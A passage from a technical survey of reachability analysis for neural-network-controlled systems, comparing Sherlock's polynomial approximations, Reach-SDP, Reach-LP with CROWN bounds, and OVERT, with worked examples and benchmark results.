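An exact alternative would follow the network's linear regions and switch control laws at each boundary. Dutta and colleagues decided against it because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and cutting a Taylor model along a boundary loses precision.

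### Fitting the polynomial

Sherlock samples states from the current set, runs the network on each one and fits a polynomial by least squares. Plain least squares often gives large coefficients, which slow the later error computation. Dutta and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. They also build the polynomial by degree, first fitting a linear function and then fitting a purely quadratic one to the remaining error. They stop once the largest remaining error at the samples is within tolerance, which favors low degrees.

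As a small example, take the one-neuron network F(x) = ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], with samples at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Without a penalty, the least-squares quadratic is

p(x) = 0.086 + 0.5x + 0.429x².

At the samples, F − p ranges from −0.086 to 0.057. This range is not a valid error interval, because F − p reaches 0.060 between two samples, at x = 0.583. The samples miss very little here, but a larger network could have a narrow spike between two samples, where the error could be much bigger. To be sound, the interval must bound the error over the whole set. The quality of the fit affects only the interval's width.

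### Certifying the gap

The goal is to bound F(x) − p(x) over a box D of states. F is piecewise linear but p is not, so maximizing the difference directly is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem. According to Dutta and colleagues, such problems are too large for existing solvers even when the network is tiny. They instead replace p with a piecewise-linear function g that stays within ε of it, then find the range of F − g with MILPs.

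To build g, the algorithm picks a point s in the part of D not yet covered and takes the tangent plane of p at s. It places a small box with sides of length δ around s and tries to move one side at a time outward by δ. It keeps the larger box if it is still in the uncovered region and a form of interval arithmetic proves that the plane is within ε of p throughout the larger box. When no side can move further, the box and its plane become one piece of g, and the algorithm continues with the rest of D.

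This fails if even the first small box is too large for the tolerance. Let m be the largest absolute eigenvalue of p's matrix of second derivatives anywhere in D. At a distance r from s, the polynomial differs from its tangent plane by at most mr²/2, so in n dimensions

δ = √(2ε/(mn))

is always small enough. The implementation takes a simpler route and raises ε whenever the first box fails the check. Pieces that it has already built remain valid because they satisfy a stricter tolerance.

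In the MILP, each ReLU has its usual 0/1 variable from the big-M encoding. Each piece j of g, with box [aⱼ, bⱼ] and plane cⱼ·x + dⱼ, gets another 0/1 variable lⱼ. If z is the value of g and D is the box [a_D, b_D], the constraints for K pieces are:

- l₁ + … + l_K = 1
- aⱼlⱼ + a_D(1 − lⱼ) ≤ x ≤ bⱼlⱼ + b_D(1 − lⱼ)
- cⱼ·x + dⱼ − 2M(1 − lⱼ) ≤ z ≤ cⱼ·x + dⱼ + 2M(1 − lⱼ)

As in Sherlock's encoding of tanh, only the piece with lⱼ = 1 applies. That piece confines x to its box and makes z equal to its plane. The constant 2M is large enough to disable the other pieces because M bounds the absolute value of g and of every plane over D. Where two boxes share a face, the solver may use either plane, which can only widen the result.

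Sherlock then bounds F − g from above and below with its 2018 combination of local search and MILP. If the result is [a, b], the two errors add up as F − p = (F − g) + (g − p), so

F(x) ∈ p(x) + [a − ε, b + ε] for every x in D.

For the one-neuron example, the table shows what happens if g consists of tangents at the midpoints of equal pieces.

| Pieces | ε | Range of F − g | Certified error interval |
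|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.107 | [0.021, 0.093] | [−0.086, 0.200] |
| 4 | 0.027 | [−0.059, 0.084] | [−0.086, 0.111] |
| 8 | 0.007 | [−0.079, 0.064] | [−0.086, 0.071] |
| True range of F − p | – | – | [−0.086, 0.060] |

Doubling the number of pieces divides ε by four. This p is convex, so its tangents lie below it and adding ε at the top only loosens the upper ends. With four pieces, leaving it out would lower the upper end from 0.111 to 0.084. The general method adds ε on both sides because a fitted polynomial can curve either way.

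To see the effect on a closed loop, let the plant be ẋ = −u with a control period of 1 and u = F(x). The next state is x − F(x), which equals x for negative x and 0 otherwise, so the set [−1, 1] becomes [−1, 0]. Range analysis combines [−1, 1] with the control range [0, 1] and gets [−2, 1], three times the true width. With the four-piece error interval, the next state lies in

−0.086 + 0.5x − 0.429x² + [−0.111, 0.086],

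which is contained in [−1.125, 0.146]. This is 27% wider than the true set.

The MILP represents the network exactly, but the error interval J cannot be narrower than the range of the polynomial's actual error, which is 0.146 wide in this example. Bounding the error much more finely than that would take solver time and barely change the reachable set. Branch and bound maintains a valid upper bound on the maximum while it runs, so stopping it early would be sound and would only widen J somewhat. Dutta and colleagues did not test how much time this would save.

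For Tora, they published the polynomial for a set that is 0.1 wide in each variable:

q(x) = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + (ten quadratic terms),

with an error of at most 0.0178. The quadratic terms together vary by less than 0.001 over this set, so the fit is linear for practical purposes. The linear terms vary by 0.43, about twelve times the width of the error interval. Adding the control range to x₄ would widen it from 0.1 to about 0.5 or more after one period. With the polynomial, x₄ + u contains −1.1x₄ instead of two unrelated terms, and the width is 0.37. At least 0.3 of that is genuine variation.

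### Degree and number of pieces

A quadratic polynomial in n variables has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 15 for Tora and 171 for a system with 17 variables. A higher degree means more coefficients to fit and usually more pieces in g. It also gives Flow* more work, because substituting a Taylor model into a quadratic doubles the degree before Flow* truncates the result.

The extra degree helps little around a kink in the network. As the set shrinks, the error of a quadratic fit to a smooth function falls with the cube of the set's width. Across a kink, however, the error falls only in proportion to the width, whatever the degree, because ReLU(sx) = s·ReLU(x) for positive s. Raising the degree on a fixed set doesn't help much either, since the smallest possible error for a single kink falls roughly as one over the degree. Dutta and colleagues used degree 2 in all their tests.

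The number of pieces is a bigger problem because each piece adds a 0/1 variable to the MILP. Cutting every axis into ten intervals would give 10,000 boxes for four variables and 10¹⁷ for 17. To avoid this, Dutta and colleagues write the polynomial as a sum of smaller ones. Each term of a quadratic involves at most two variables, so each summand needs pieces in only two dimensions. Each of the J summands gets a tolerance of ε/J, so the total error stays within ε.

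Seventeen variables form up to 136 pairs. The tighter tolerance requires about √136 times as many cuts per axis, so the total could still be around 1.8 million pieces. The method remains practical because the fitted polynomials are often close to linear and need few pieces. In the ten smaller benchmarks, the most pieces any control step needed was 156.

### The benchmarks

Dutta and colleagues tested ten systems with two to four state variables and a quadrotor with 17, all on a laptop. They trained the controllers to imitate model predictive control. The goal was to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2, although this cannot apply to the car, which starts at a position of about 9.5. The table gives the initial width of the widest coordinate, and the largest error bound and largest number of pieces over all control steps.

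| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Initial width | Control steps | Error bound | Pieces | Time | Share for error MILPs | Share for Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.66 | 31 | 6.5 s | 14% | 81% |
| 2 | 2 | 156 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 | 31 | 46 s | 42% | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.019 | 7 | 40 s | 11% | 86% |
| 4 | 3 | 156 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.037 | 76 | 22 s | 63% | 30% |
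| 5 | 3 | 156 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.00007 | 4 | 20 s | 45% | 51% |
| 6 | 3 | 106 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.027 | 6 | 15 s | 12% | 83% |
| 7 | 3 | 500 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.012 | 58 | 57 s | 93% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 106 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.06 | 156 | 13 s | 13% | 75% |
| 9 (Tora) | 4 | 300 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.068 | 86 | 37 s | 80% | 16% |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.02 | 16 | 18 min | 0.9% | 98% |

Plain range analysis failed on all ten. *Demo Abstract : Sherlock* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that it also failed on the quadrotor. Neither paper gives the step at which a run failed, except for Tora, so the results show that the polynomial helps but not by how much.

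The error MILPs, the exact part of the computation, took more than half the time on only three systems, and Flow* took more than half on the other seven. Fitting the polynomial and building g together never took more than about 9%. As in the 2018 tests, the number of neurons is a poor predictor of the solver's workload. The controllers for benchmark 7 and the car both have 500 neurons, but the MILPs took about 2.7 seconds per control step on benchmark 7 and 0.2 on the car. Benchmark 7's controller has two hidden layers, while the car's has one, and the car started from a smaller set.

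The size of the initial set seems to matter more for the error than the number of neurons. The two systems with the widest initial sets also had the largest error bounds, even though one of their controllers has only 56 neurons. The systems have different plants and controllers, so this comparison is rough.

The quadrotor model has 17 variables, but its small initial set makes the result less impressive. Nine variables started in intervals 0.01 wide, and the other eight each started at a single known value. Dutta and colleagues computed the model's reachable sets over ten units of time, and g stayed within 0.00018 of the polynomial, but they gave no running time.

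### Failures and later comparisons

Dutta and colleagues name two situations in which the method struggles. The first is a large initial set, which causes large approximation errors or requires a high-degree polynomial. The second is when trajectories move apart before they converge, as they do in the quadrotor, because the plant then amplifies the error intervals from earlier steps. The available remedy for the second is to split the state space into smaller parts, which takes a lot of computation for large systems. More exact optimization would help with neither problem, because a MILP can measure the polynomial's approximation error but not reduce it.

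According to the demo abstract, when Sherlock fails to prove safety, it looks for actual failing trajectories using a gradient-based search with random restarts. If it finds any, it adds them to the training data, retrains the controller, and starts verification again.

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes a friendly competition in which the developers of Sherlock, NNV and Verisig each ran their own tool on five benchmarks. Sherlock verified Tora in 19 seconds, benchmark 7 in 41 seconds and the car in five and a half minutes. On a cruise-control problem, a linear polynomial was enough, and the run took less than four seconds. That run covered only a twentieth of the specified range for the lead car's position, but the developers say the rest could be verified in similar pieces.

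Neither NNV nor Verisig had results for benchmark 7 or the car. The plant analysis that NNV relies on ran out of memory on benchmark 7, and the NNV version in the competition could not handle the car's two control inputs. Verisig did not support ReLUs. But three of the five benchmarks came from Sherlock's test suite, and the organizers chose not to rank the tools.

Sherlock had no result for the fifth benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart. The benchmark's controller pushes the cart with a force of either −10 or 10, depending on which of two network outputs is larger. Because a polynomial is continuous, any error interval that covers both sides of this jump must be at least 20 wide. This is as wide as the controller's full output range, so the polynomial has no advantage over plain range analysis wherever the current set crosses the switching boundary.

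Newer tools were much faster. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) reports that Sherlock took 526 seconds on a car benchmark with 500 neurons, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 3 for its own method. The paper attributes this partly to Sherlock's use of one polynomial for the whole network, which it says is often imprecise. That may not be the main reason here, because Flow* accounted for more than 97% of Sherlock's running time in both of the 2019 tests on the car. A faster error computation would therefore have saved almost no time, and a tighter polynomial would have helped only if it also made Flow*'s integration easier.

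*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) makes a more recent criticism of Taylor models. It proves that for some functions, such as 1/(1 + x²), no Taylor expansion of any degree is accurate on sets beyond a certain width. Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point, have no such limit. Sherlock's regression also fits the controller over a whole set, so the criticism applies only to Flow*'s treatment of the plant. It probably matters little for the 2019 benchmarks, whose equations contain only polynomials, sines and cosines. In Xie and Alanwar's discrete-time setting, the two kinds of expansion give identical results for polynomial plants, and Chebyshev polynomials improve on Taylor expansions by only a constant factor for functions like the sine.

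Xie and Alanwar still list the 2019 polynomial method as Sherlock's approach to closed loops, alongside *ReachNN*, a 2019 tool that uses Bernstein polynomials. Sherlock's code and benchmarks remain public on the GitHub account souradeep-111, which also has a separate repository called sherlock_2. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the tool. In 2021, *POLAR*, which compared several verifiers for neural controllers, still described Sherlock as limited to ReLU networks.

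## Reach-LP: linear bounds on the controller, one step at a time

Reach-LP encloses a neural network controller between two affine functions of the state, which it recomputes at every time step. Like Sherlock's polynomials, these functions preserve the link between the state and the control input, but finding them takes no integer variables. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) introduced the method for linear plants. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) made it faster and extended it to some nonlinear plants. Everett and his colleagues wanted a quicker alternative to Reach-SDP, an earlier method that gives tighter sets but takes much longer.

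### Quadratic constraints in Reach-SDP

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, study a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu + c with a ReLU controller. They describe a neuron with pre-activation z and output y by three conditions:

- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y² = zy

The equation allows only y = 0 or y = z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two, so the description is exact. Optimizing under quadratic conditions like these is NP-hard in general. Reach-SDP therefore searches for a weighted sum of the conditions that proves a bound, instead of solving the exact problem.

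Suppose z lies in [−1, 1], so that 1 − z² ≥ 0, and we want to prove that y ≤ 1. This identity does it:

2(1 − y) = (1 − z²) + 2(zy − y²) + (1 − y)² + (z − y)².

The first term on the right is nonnegative for every allowed z, the second is zero for a ReLU, and squares are never negative. The left side is therefore nonnegative, so y ≤ 1.

The proof depends on finding weights, here 1 and 2, that leave only squares. This search is a semidefinite program (SDP), a generalization of an LP in which a matrix of unknowns must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Reach-SDP combines the conditions for the current set, all the neurons and the plant in one such matrix. For each face direction a of the next set, it finds the smallest b for which some choice of weights proves a·x′ ≤ b.

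The SDP can also include conditions on pairs of neurons. When z rises, a ReLU's output rises by at most the same amount and never falls, so for any two neurons i and j,

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ).

A relaxation that handles each neuron separately has no such conditions, which is one reason Reach-SDP can be tighter. But Reach-SDP is slow, because its matrix has a row for every neuron and each face at each time step needs its own SDP. According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), solving time grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons.

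Hu and colleagues tested Reach-SDP on a quadrotor and on a double integrator, which is an object moving along a line under a controllable force. The double integrator's controller had 15 neurons. They proved that if the object starts at any position between 2.5 and 3 with any velocity between −0.25 and 0.25, its position and velocity are both within 0.25 of zero after six steps. They acknowledge that Sherlock's MILPs would give exact bounds in the chosen face directions, but argue that they scale poorly with the size of the network and with the volume and dimension of the initial set.

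### From one ReLU to the whole controller

Reach-LP uses linear inequalities instead of quadratic ones. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < h, the tightest convex relaxation in terms of z is a triangle:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

The third line joins the points (l, 0) and (h, h) of the ReLU's graph. It is furthest from the true output at z = 0, where the gap is −lh/(h − l), or h/2 if l = −h.

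One could put the triangles of all neurons into one LP, the triangle LP. Everett and colleagues instead use CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN keeps the triangle's upper line but only one lower line, y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The usual rule is α = 1 if h > −l and α = 0 if h < −l, because this leaves less area between the two lines.

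With one line on each side, CROWN can eliminate the neurons by substitution, working backward from the output. To find an upper bound on a control input u, it takes these steps:

1. Write u as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. The result is affine in that layer's pre-activations. Write those in terms of the previous layer's outputs and go back to step 2.
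4. Stop when only the state x remains.

For a lower bound, CROWN swaps the upper and lower lines. Together the two passes give

K⁻x + k⁻ ≤ u ≤ K⁺x + k⁺ for every x in the current set.

The lines depend on l and h, so CROWN first bounds the pre-activations of each hidden layer in the same way, working forward from the input. For m layers of n neurons, the whole calculation takes on the order of m²n³ operations. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for tanh and sigmoid neurons, with different upper and lower lines.

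### From control bounds to the next set

Let a be a face direction of the next set. For the linear plant,

a·x′ = aAx + (aB)u + a·c.

Each entry of the row aB is the effect of one control input on a·x′. If an entry is positive, a·x′ is largest when that input is at its upper bound. If it is negative, a·x′ is largest at the lower bound. Let K and k contain the bounds selected in this way. Then

a·x′ ≤ a(A + BK)x + a(Bk + c).

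For example, the double integrator's position p and velocity v obey p′ = p + v + 0.5u and v′ = v + u. Reach-LP uses the upper bound on u to bound p′ from above, but it uses the lower bound on u to bound p′ − v′ = p − 0.5u from above, because the coefficient of u is negative there.

Reach-LP then maximizes the right-hand side over the current set. If this set is a polyhedron, the problem is an LP whose only variables are the state coordinates, because CROWN has already eliminated the neurons. Solving one LP per face gives the next set.

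For a box with center x₀ and half-widths εᵢ, even this small LP is unnecessary. If m = a(A + BK), the maximum of m·x over the box is

m·x₀ + |m₁|ε₁ + … + |mₙ|εₙ.

Similar formulas exist for balls in other norms. The fastest version of Reach-LP uses the closed form instead of an LP solver. It computes the same sets, and on a five-step double-integrator problem it cut the time from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds.

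Affine bounds keep the dependence of the control on the state. In the vector m, the plant's coefficients aA and the controller's coefficients aBK add up before the formula takes absolute values, so they can cancel, which they can't do in a range-based analysis. Some dependence is still lost because the true control can be anywhere between its two bounds, and the bound on each face may use a different control for the same state. Reach-LP also restarts from an explicit set at every step, so these errors compound. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the alternative of applying CROWN once to T connected copies of the loop.

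Reach-LP needs only a small change to handle noise. Everett and colleagues allow sensor noise ν, which is added to the state the controller receives, and process noise ω, which acts on the plant. Each noise coordinate must lie in a known interval, but its distribution can be unknown. CROWN computes its bounds over the current set enlarged by the sensor noise. The bound on a·x′ then gains the terms aBKν and a·ω, and Reach-LP sets each noise coordinate to the end of its interval that makes the bound largest.

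The journal paper's formula selects the process noise by the signs of aB instead of a. This is presumably a misprint, since ω acts on the state directly, not through B. With a = 1 and B = −1, the printed rule would use the smallest noise value in an upper bound, making the bound unsound.

Everett and colleagues handle actuator limits by appending two ReLU layers to the network, because clipping a control value v to the limits u₁ and u₂ is the same as computing u₂ − ReLU(u₂ − u₁ − ReLU(v − u₁)). They set the slope of each added ReLU's lower linear bound to 0, because otherwise the relaxed control could exceed the limits.

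### How the slopes change the answer

The halving loop has the plant x′ = x + u and a controller that computes u = −0.5x with two ReLUs. On [−1, 1], both pre-activations range from −1 to 1, so CROWN's rule is tied. With slope α on both neurons, the bounds are

u within 0.25 of −(0.25 + 0.5α)x,

x′ within 0.25 of (0.75 − 0.5α)x.

With slope 1, the computed next set is [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact. With slope 0, it is [−1, 1], as if the controller had no effect. The calculation scales with the set, so at every later step slope 1 halves the computed set, as the true set halves, while with slope 0 the computed set never shrinks.

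Slope 0 gives the exact control range, [−0.5, 0.5], while slope 1 gives only [−1, 1]. Slope 0 is therefore better for output range analysis, even though it is worse for this closed loop. A method that tunes the slopes should tune them for a·x′ rather than for u.

Fixed slopes can also be loose when nothing cancels. The example network from the first Sherlock section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), has the exact range [0, 0.5] on [−1, 1]. Its second neuron has pre-activation bounds −1.5 and 0.5, so CROWN gives it a lower slope of 0 and an upper line of (x + 1)/4. The bounds on the output are

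αx − (x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2,

where α is the first neuron's lower slope. The upper bound reaches 1. The lower bound reaches −1 whether α is 0 or 1, so CROWN's range is [−1, 1].

The triangle LP gives [−0.5, 0.75] because it can use both lower lines of each triangle at once. Intermediate slopes give the same interval here. A slope of 0.5 on the first neuron makes the lower bound −0.5 everywhere, and a slope of 0.25 on the second makes the upper bound 0.75 everywhere. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for such slopes by gradient ascent.

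Better slopes can't remove all the slack in the bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) examined a framework that covers the LP-based verifiers of the time, and found that even its best relaxation gave loose results in every case tested. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a relaxation of each neuron that is tighter than the triangle. Everett and colleagues used a simpler approach, reducing the size of the input set.

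### Splitting the initial set

Smaller input sets help because some unstable neurons become stable and need no relaxation, and the triangles of the others shrink. Splitting the example network's inputs at 0 makes the triangle LP exact. On [−1, 0], both neurons are inactive and f is 0. On [0, 1], the first neuron is active, and the triangle LP gives the exact range [0, 0.5].

| Method | Range on [−1, 1] | Range after splitting at 0 |
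|---|---|---|
| CROWN, slopes of 0 or 1 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Triangle LP | [−0.5, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] |
| Exact | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |

With fixed slopes, CROWN still misses the true maximum after the split. On [0, 1] the second neuron's bounds are −0.5 and 0.5, and slopes of 0 and 1 both give an upper bound of 1. A slope of 0.5 would give exactly 0.5.

The uniform partitioner cuts the initial set into a grid, runs Reach-LP on each cell for the full number of steps, and takes the union of the results at each step. The cells don't interact, so the computation is easy to run in parallel.

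The guided partitioner uses simulation to decide where to cut the initial set. It simulates trajectories from random initial states and draws a box around the sampled states at each step. It then runs Reach-LP on the whole initial set and repeatedly takes the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the sampled box, cuts it in half and analyzes both halves. A cell needs no further cuts if its computed sets lie inside the sampled boxes, because refining it would not shrink the overall box. The samples only guide the cuts, so an unrepresentative sample can waste time but cannot make the result unsound. Everett and colleagues illustrate this method with plots but don't report its running times or errors.

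The main limit of partitioning is again that the number of cells grows with dimension. Splitting each axis into four parts gives 16 cells for two state variables and 4,096 for six. Each run on the six-variable quadrotor takes about 0.11 seconds, so 4,096 cells would take around seven and a half minutes. For a plant with 270 state variables, halving every axis would produce about 10⁸¹ cells. Guided cuts can avoid axes that don't matter, but the number of cells still grows quickly when many coordinates contribute to the error.

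### The double-integrator comparison

Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator with a controller that had two hidden layers of five neurons each. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1. The partitioned versions used 16 cells.

| Method | Time, journal | Error, journal | Time, conference | Error, conference |
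|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control range from CROWN | 0.023 s | 654,556 | – | – |
| Control range from guided intervals | 0.888 s | 70,218 | – | – |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 0.263 s | 34 | 9.87 s | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 | 20.31 s | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 670 s | 12 | 347 s | 19.35 |

On this benchmark, keeping the control's dependence on the state reduces the error far more than tightening the control range does. Reach-LP and the analysis that uses only CROWN's control range share the same relaxation of the network and take about the same time, but Reach-LP keeps the state in the formula, which reduces the error by a factor of about 400. The guided intervals, which partition the network's inputs to get a tighter control range, take much longer and still have an error 44 times that of Reach-LP.

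The journal paper's abstract claims that partitioned Reach-LP reduces conservatism (the excess size of the computed sets) fivefold compared with unpartitioned Reach-SDP, with 150 times less computation. The table supports this, with an error 6.1 times smaller and a computation time 162 times shorter. However, the error is a ratio of areas, so the average improvement per side is only a factor of about 2.4. According to the caption, unpartitioned Reach-LP is 4,000 times faster than Reach-SDP, but the table gives a factor of about 2,500.

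The conference paper reports a tenfold smaller error in half the time. Its version of Reach-LP used an LP solver, and much of the later speedup comes from replacing that solver with a closed form. Reach-SDP also took twice as long in the journal tests, which inflates the speedup. Compared with the conference paper's 20 seconds, the journal version of partitioned Reach-LP would be about 77 times faster.

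Comparing partitioned Reach-LP with unpartitioned Reach-SDP favors Reach-LP. When both use 16 cells, Reach-SDP has about a third of Reach-LP's error in the journal results but uses about 2,500 times as much computation. In the conference tests the errors are almost equal, so the benefit of the SDP after partitioning seems to depend on the controller. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of cells is also unfair, because Reach-LP could process about 2,600 cells in the time of one unpartitioned Reach-SDP run, enough for a grid of roughly 51 by 51 with two state variables.

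A smaller error doesn't always change whether verification succeeds. The conference paper's verification test was to prove that the system avoids an unsafe region and reaches a small box around the origin within five steps. Only unpartitioned Reach-LP failed. Unpartitioned Reach-SDP succeeded even though its error was ten times that of partitioned Reach-LP.

The difference in speed grows with the depth of the network. With ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75. Adding faces to the computed polyhedra tightens the sets, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of faces.

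### Larger and nonlinear plants

The quadrotor has three position and three velocity variables, and its controller has 64 neurons. Gravity and tilt enter the equations through the tangents of the pitch and roll angles. Everett and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, treat those tangents as control inputs, which makes the plant linear. Reach-LP computed sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds, compared with 4.89 seconds for the conference version, which used an LP solver. The sets contained all the sampled states, with and without noise.

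These sets describe a discrete approximation of the quadrotor. Everett and colleagues use Euler integration, which updates the position with the velocity at the start of each step and ignores acceleration during the step. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a tilt limit of 20 degrees, this can misplace the horizontal position by almost 2 centimeters per step. The exact update for a constant control input is also linear, so Reach-LP could use it without extra computation. Unlike Flow*'s sets, Reach-LP's would still not cover the time between steps.

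Everett and colleagues also tested Reach-LP on a much larger plant, a model of a component of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three control inputs. Each analysis took about 25 seconds. The plant's size adds fairly little computation because its equations are linear and the calculation has no variables for individual neurons. They plot only two of the 270 coordinates and give no error measurements, so the test shows that the method is fast but gives little evidence of how tight the sets are. If the sets were too loose, uniform partitioning would not be a workable way to tighten them on a plant this large.

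For polynomial plants, the function to maximize over the current set is no longer linear. Everett and colleagues introduce a new variable for each product of state variables, which gives a problem with quadratic constraints, and then relax it to an SDP. They tested this for six steps of 0.3 seconds on the Duffing oscillator, a spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term. The sets contained the samples but were looser than those for the linear plants. This version also loses the speed advantage of avoiding SDPs, although its matrix contains only state variables and their products, not neurons.

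### Newer semidefinite relaxations

Research since 2021 has made the choice between linear and semidefinite relaxations less clear. SDP-CROWN derives linear bounds from an SDP but uses a formula to solve the essential part of the SDP, so it adds only one parameter per layer to CROWN. Chiu and colleagues prove that for inputs in a Euclidean ball, its bounds on a layer of n neurons can be up to √n times tighter than bounds that treat each neuron separately. On an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it proved robustness for 63.5% of the test images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN.

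SDP-CROWN's improvement comes from the shape of the input set. CROWN uses the same lines for a ball as for the box around it, whose corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. When the input set is already a box, Chiu and colleagues note that the triangle-based bounds are essentially optimal among those that treat neurons separately. Reach-LP usually propagates boxes, so it would gain little from SDP-CROWN unless it switched to ellipsoids, which Reach-SDP already uses for the quadrotor.

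In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) keep the full SDP and tighten its quadratic constraints. For tanh neurons, they fit quadratic inequalities to the part of the curve that the network uses and prove that each one holds there. They compare the resulting output ranges with those of α-CROWN on random networks.

| Tanh network | α-CROWN's range compared with the SDP's | SDP time | α-CROWN time |
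|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, 6 layers of 16 | 24.5% narrower | 3.7 s | 23 s |
| 40 inputs, 6 layers of 16 | 13.8% narrower | 6.3 s | 22 s |
| 10 inputs, 6 layers of 64 | 10.1% wider | 301 s | 23 s |
| 40 inputs, 6 layers of 64 | 24.8% wider | 378 s | 22 s |

On the networks with narrow layers, the SDP was faster but looser than α-CROWN, the reverse of the usual trade-off. The times are only a rough guide because α-CROWN ran on different hardware. On a real aircraft controller with 27 inputs and 128 tanh neurons, the SDP's bounds were only about 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and took 28.5 seconds to compute, compared with 3.6 seconds for α-CROWN.

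The difference was much larger on ACAS Xu, a set of ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Khalife and colleagues linked neurons in blocks of up to ten and used further SDPs to tighten the pre-activation bounds layer by layer. Their output ranges were about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's. But each bound took 258 seconds on average, not counting the tightening, while α-CROWN needed 3.1 seconds for a whole network. They did not test how tight α-CROWN's ranges would be if the extra time were used to split the input set, which is how Reach-LP overtook Reach-SDP.

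All these measurements are for networks on their own, and the halving loop shows that a narrower control range need not give a smaller reachable set. A closed-loop test would have to include the plant in the SDP, as Reach-SDP does. Khalife and colleagues also found that giving their tightened pre-activation bounds to α-CROWN narrowed its ranges by about a third. Reach-LP could use such bounds too, but it would have to recompute them whenever the current set left the region where they were valid.

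## OVERT: piecewise-linear bounds on the plant, solved together with the controller

OVERT handles discrete-time nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. It encloses the plant's equations between piecewise-linear bounds and combines those bounds with an exact encoding of the controller in one MILP. Reach-LP instead relaxes the controller and works best when the plant is linear. As in Sherlock's unrolled loops, solving for plant and controller together preserves the link between state and control. The same MILP can also cover several time steps, as long as it remains small enough to solve.

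### Splitting the plant into one-variable functions

A good piecewise-linear bound on a curve is easy to find, while one on a function of many variables is hard. OVERT therefore breaks each update equation into small steps, giving every intermediate result its own variable. Sidrane and colleagues use the example f(x, y, z) = sin(x² + y − log z), with all three inputs between 1 and 2. It becomes

- v₁ = x²
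- v₂ = v₁ + y
- v₃ = log z
- v₄ = v₂ − v₃
- v₅ = sin v₄

OVERT leaves the second and fourth equations unchanged because they are linear. The other three are nonlinear, but each has only one input. Interval arithmetic gives the range of that input, such as [1.31, 6] for v₄, and OVERT bounds the function over that range. With ten pieces per function, the three functions need 30 pieces, whereas a grid with ten intervals per axis over x, y and z would have 1,000 cells. A plant may also contain minima and maxima, which are already piecewise linear.

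Products need an extra trick because they have two inputs. For positive numbers, xy = exp(log x + log y), which uses only sums and one-variable functions. Real plants often multiply negative numbers, however. In the car benchmark, the position changes at the rate x₄ cos x₃, where x₄ is the speed and x₃ the heading, and at the start the cosine is about −0.5. OVERT therefore shifts and scales both factors first. If x lies in [a, b], the new variable is

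x̂ = (x − a)/(b − a) + ξ,

which lies between ξ and 1 + ξ for a small positive constant ξ. If y lies in [c, d] and ŷ is its rescaled version, then xy equals (b − a)(d − c)x̂ŷ plus terms that are linear in x̂ and ŷ. Only x̂ŷ has to pass through the logarithms and the exponential.

This means products take more computation than they appear to, because each one needs three sets of bounds. An error of 0.02 in the sum of the logarithms becomes an error of about 2% in x̂ŷ, and the bounds on the exponential add further error. The logarithm is also steep near ξ, with a slope of 100 at ξ = 0.01, so its bounds need short pieces there.

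Once every nonlinear step has one input, OVERT replaces the equation with two inequalities. Instead of v₅ = sin v₄, the MILP contains

L(v₄) ≤ v₅ ≤ U(v₄),

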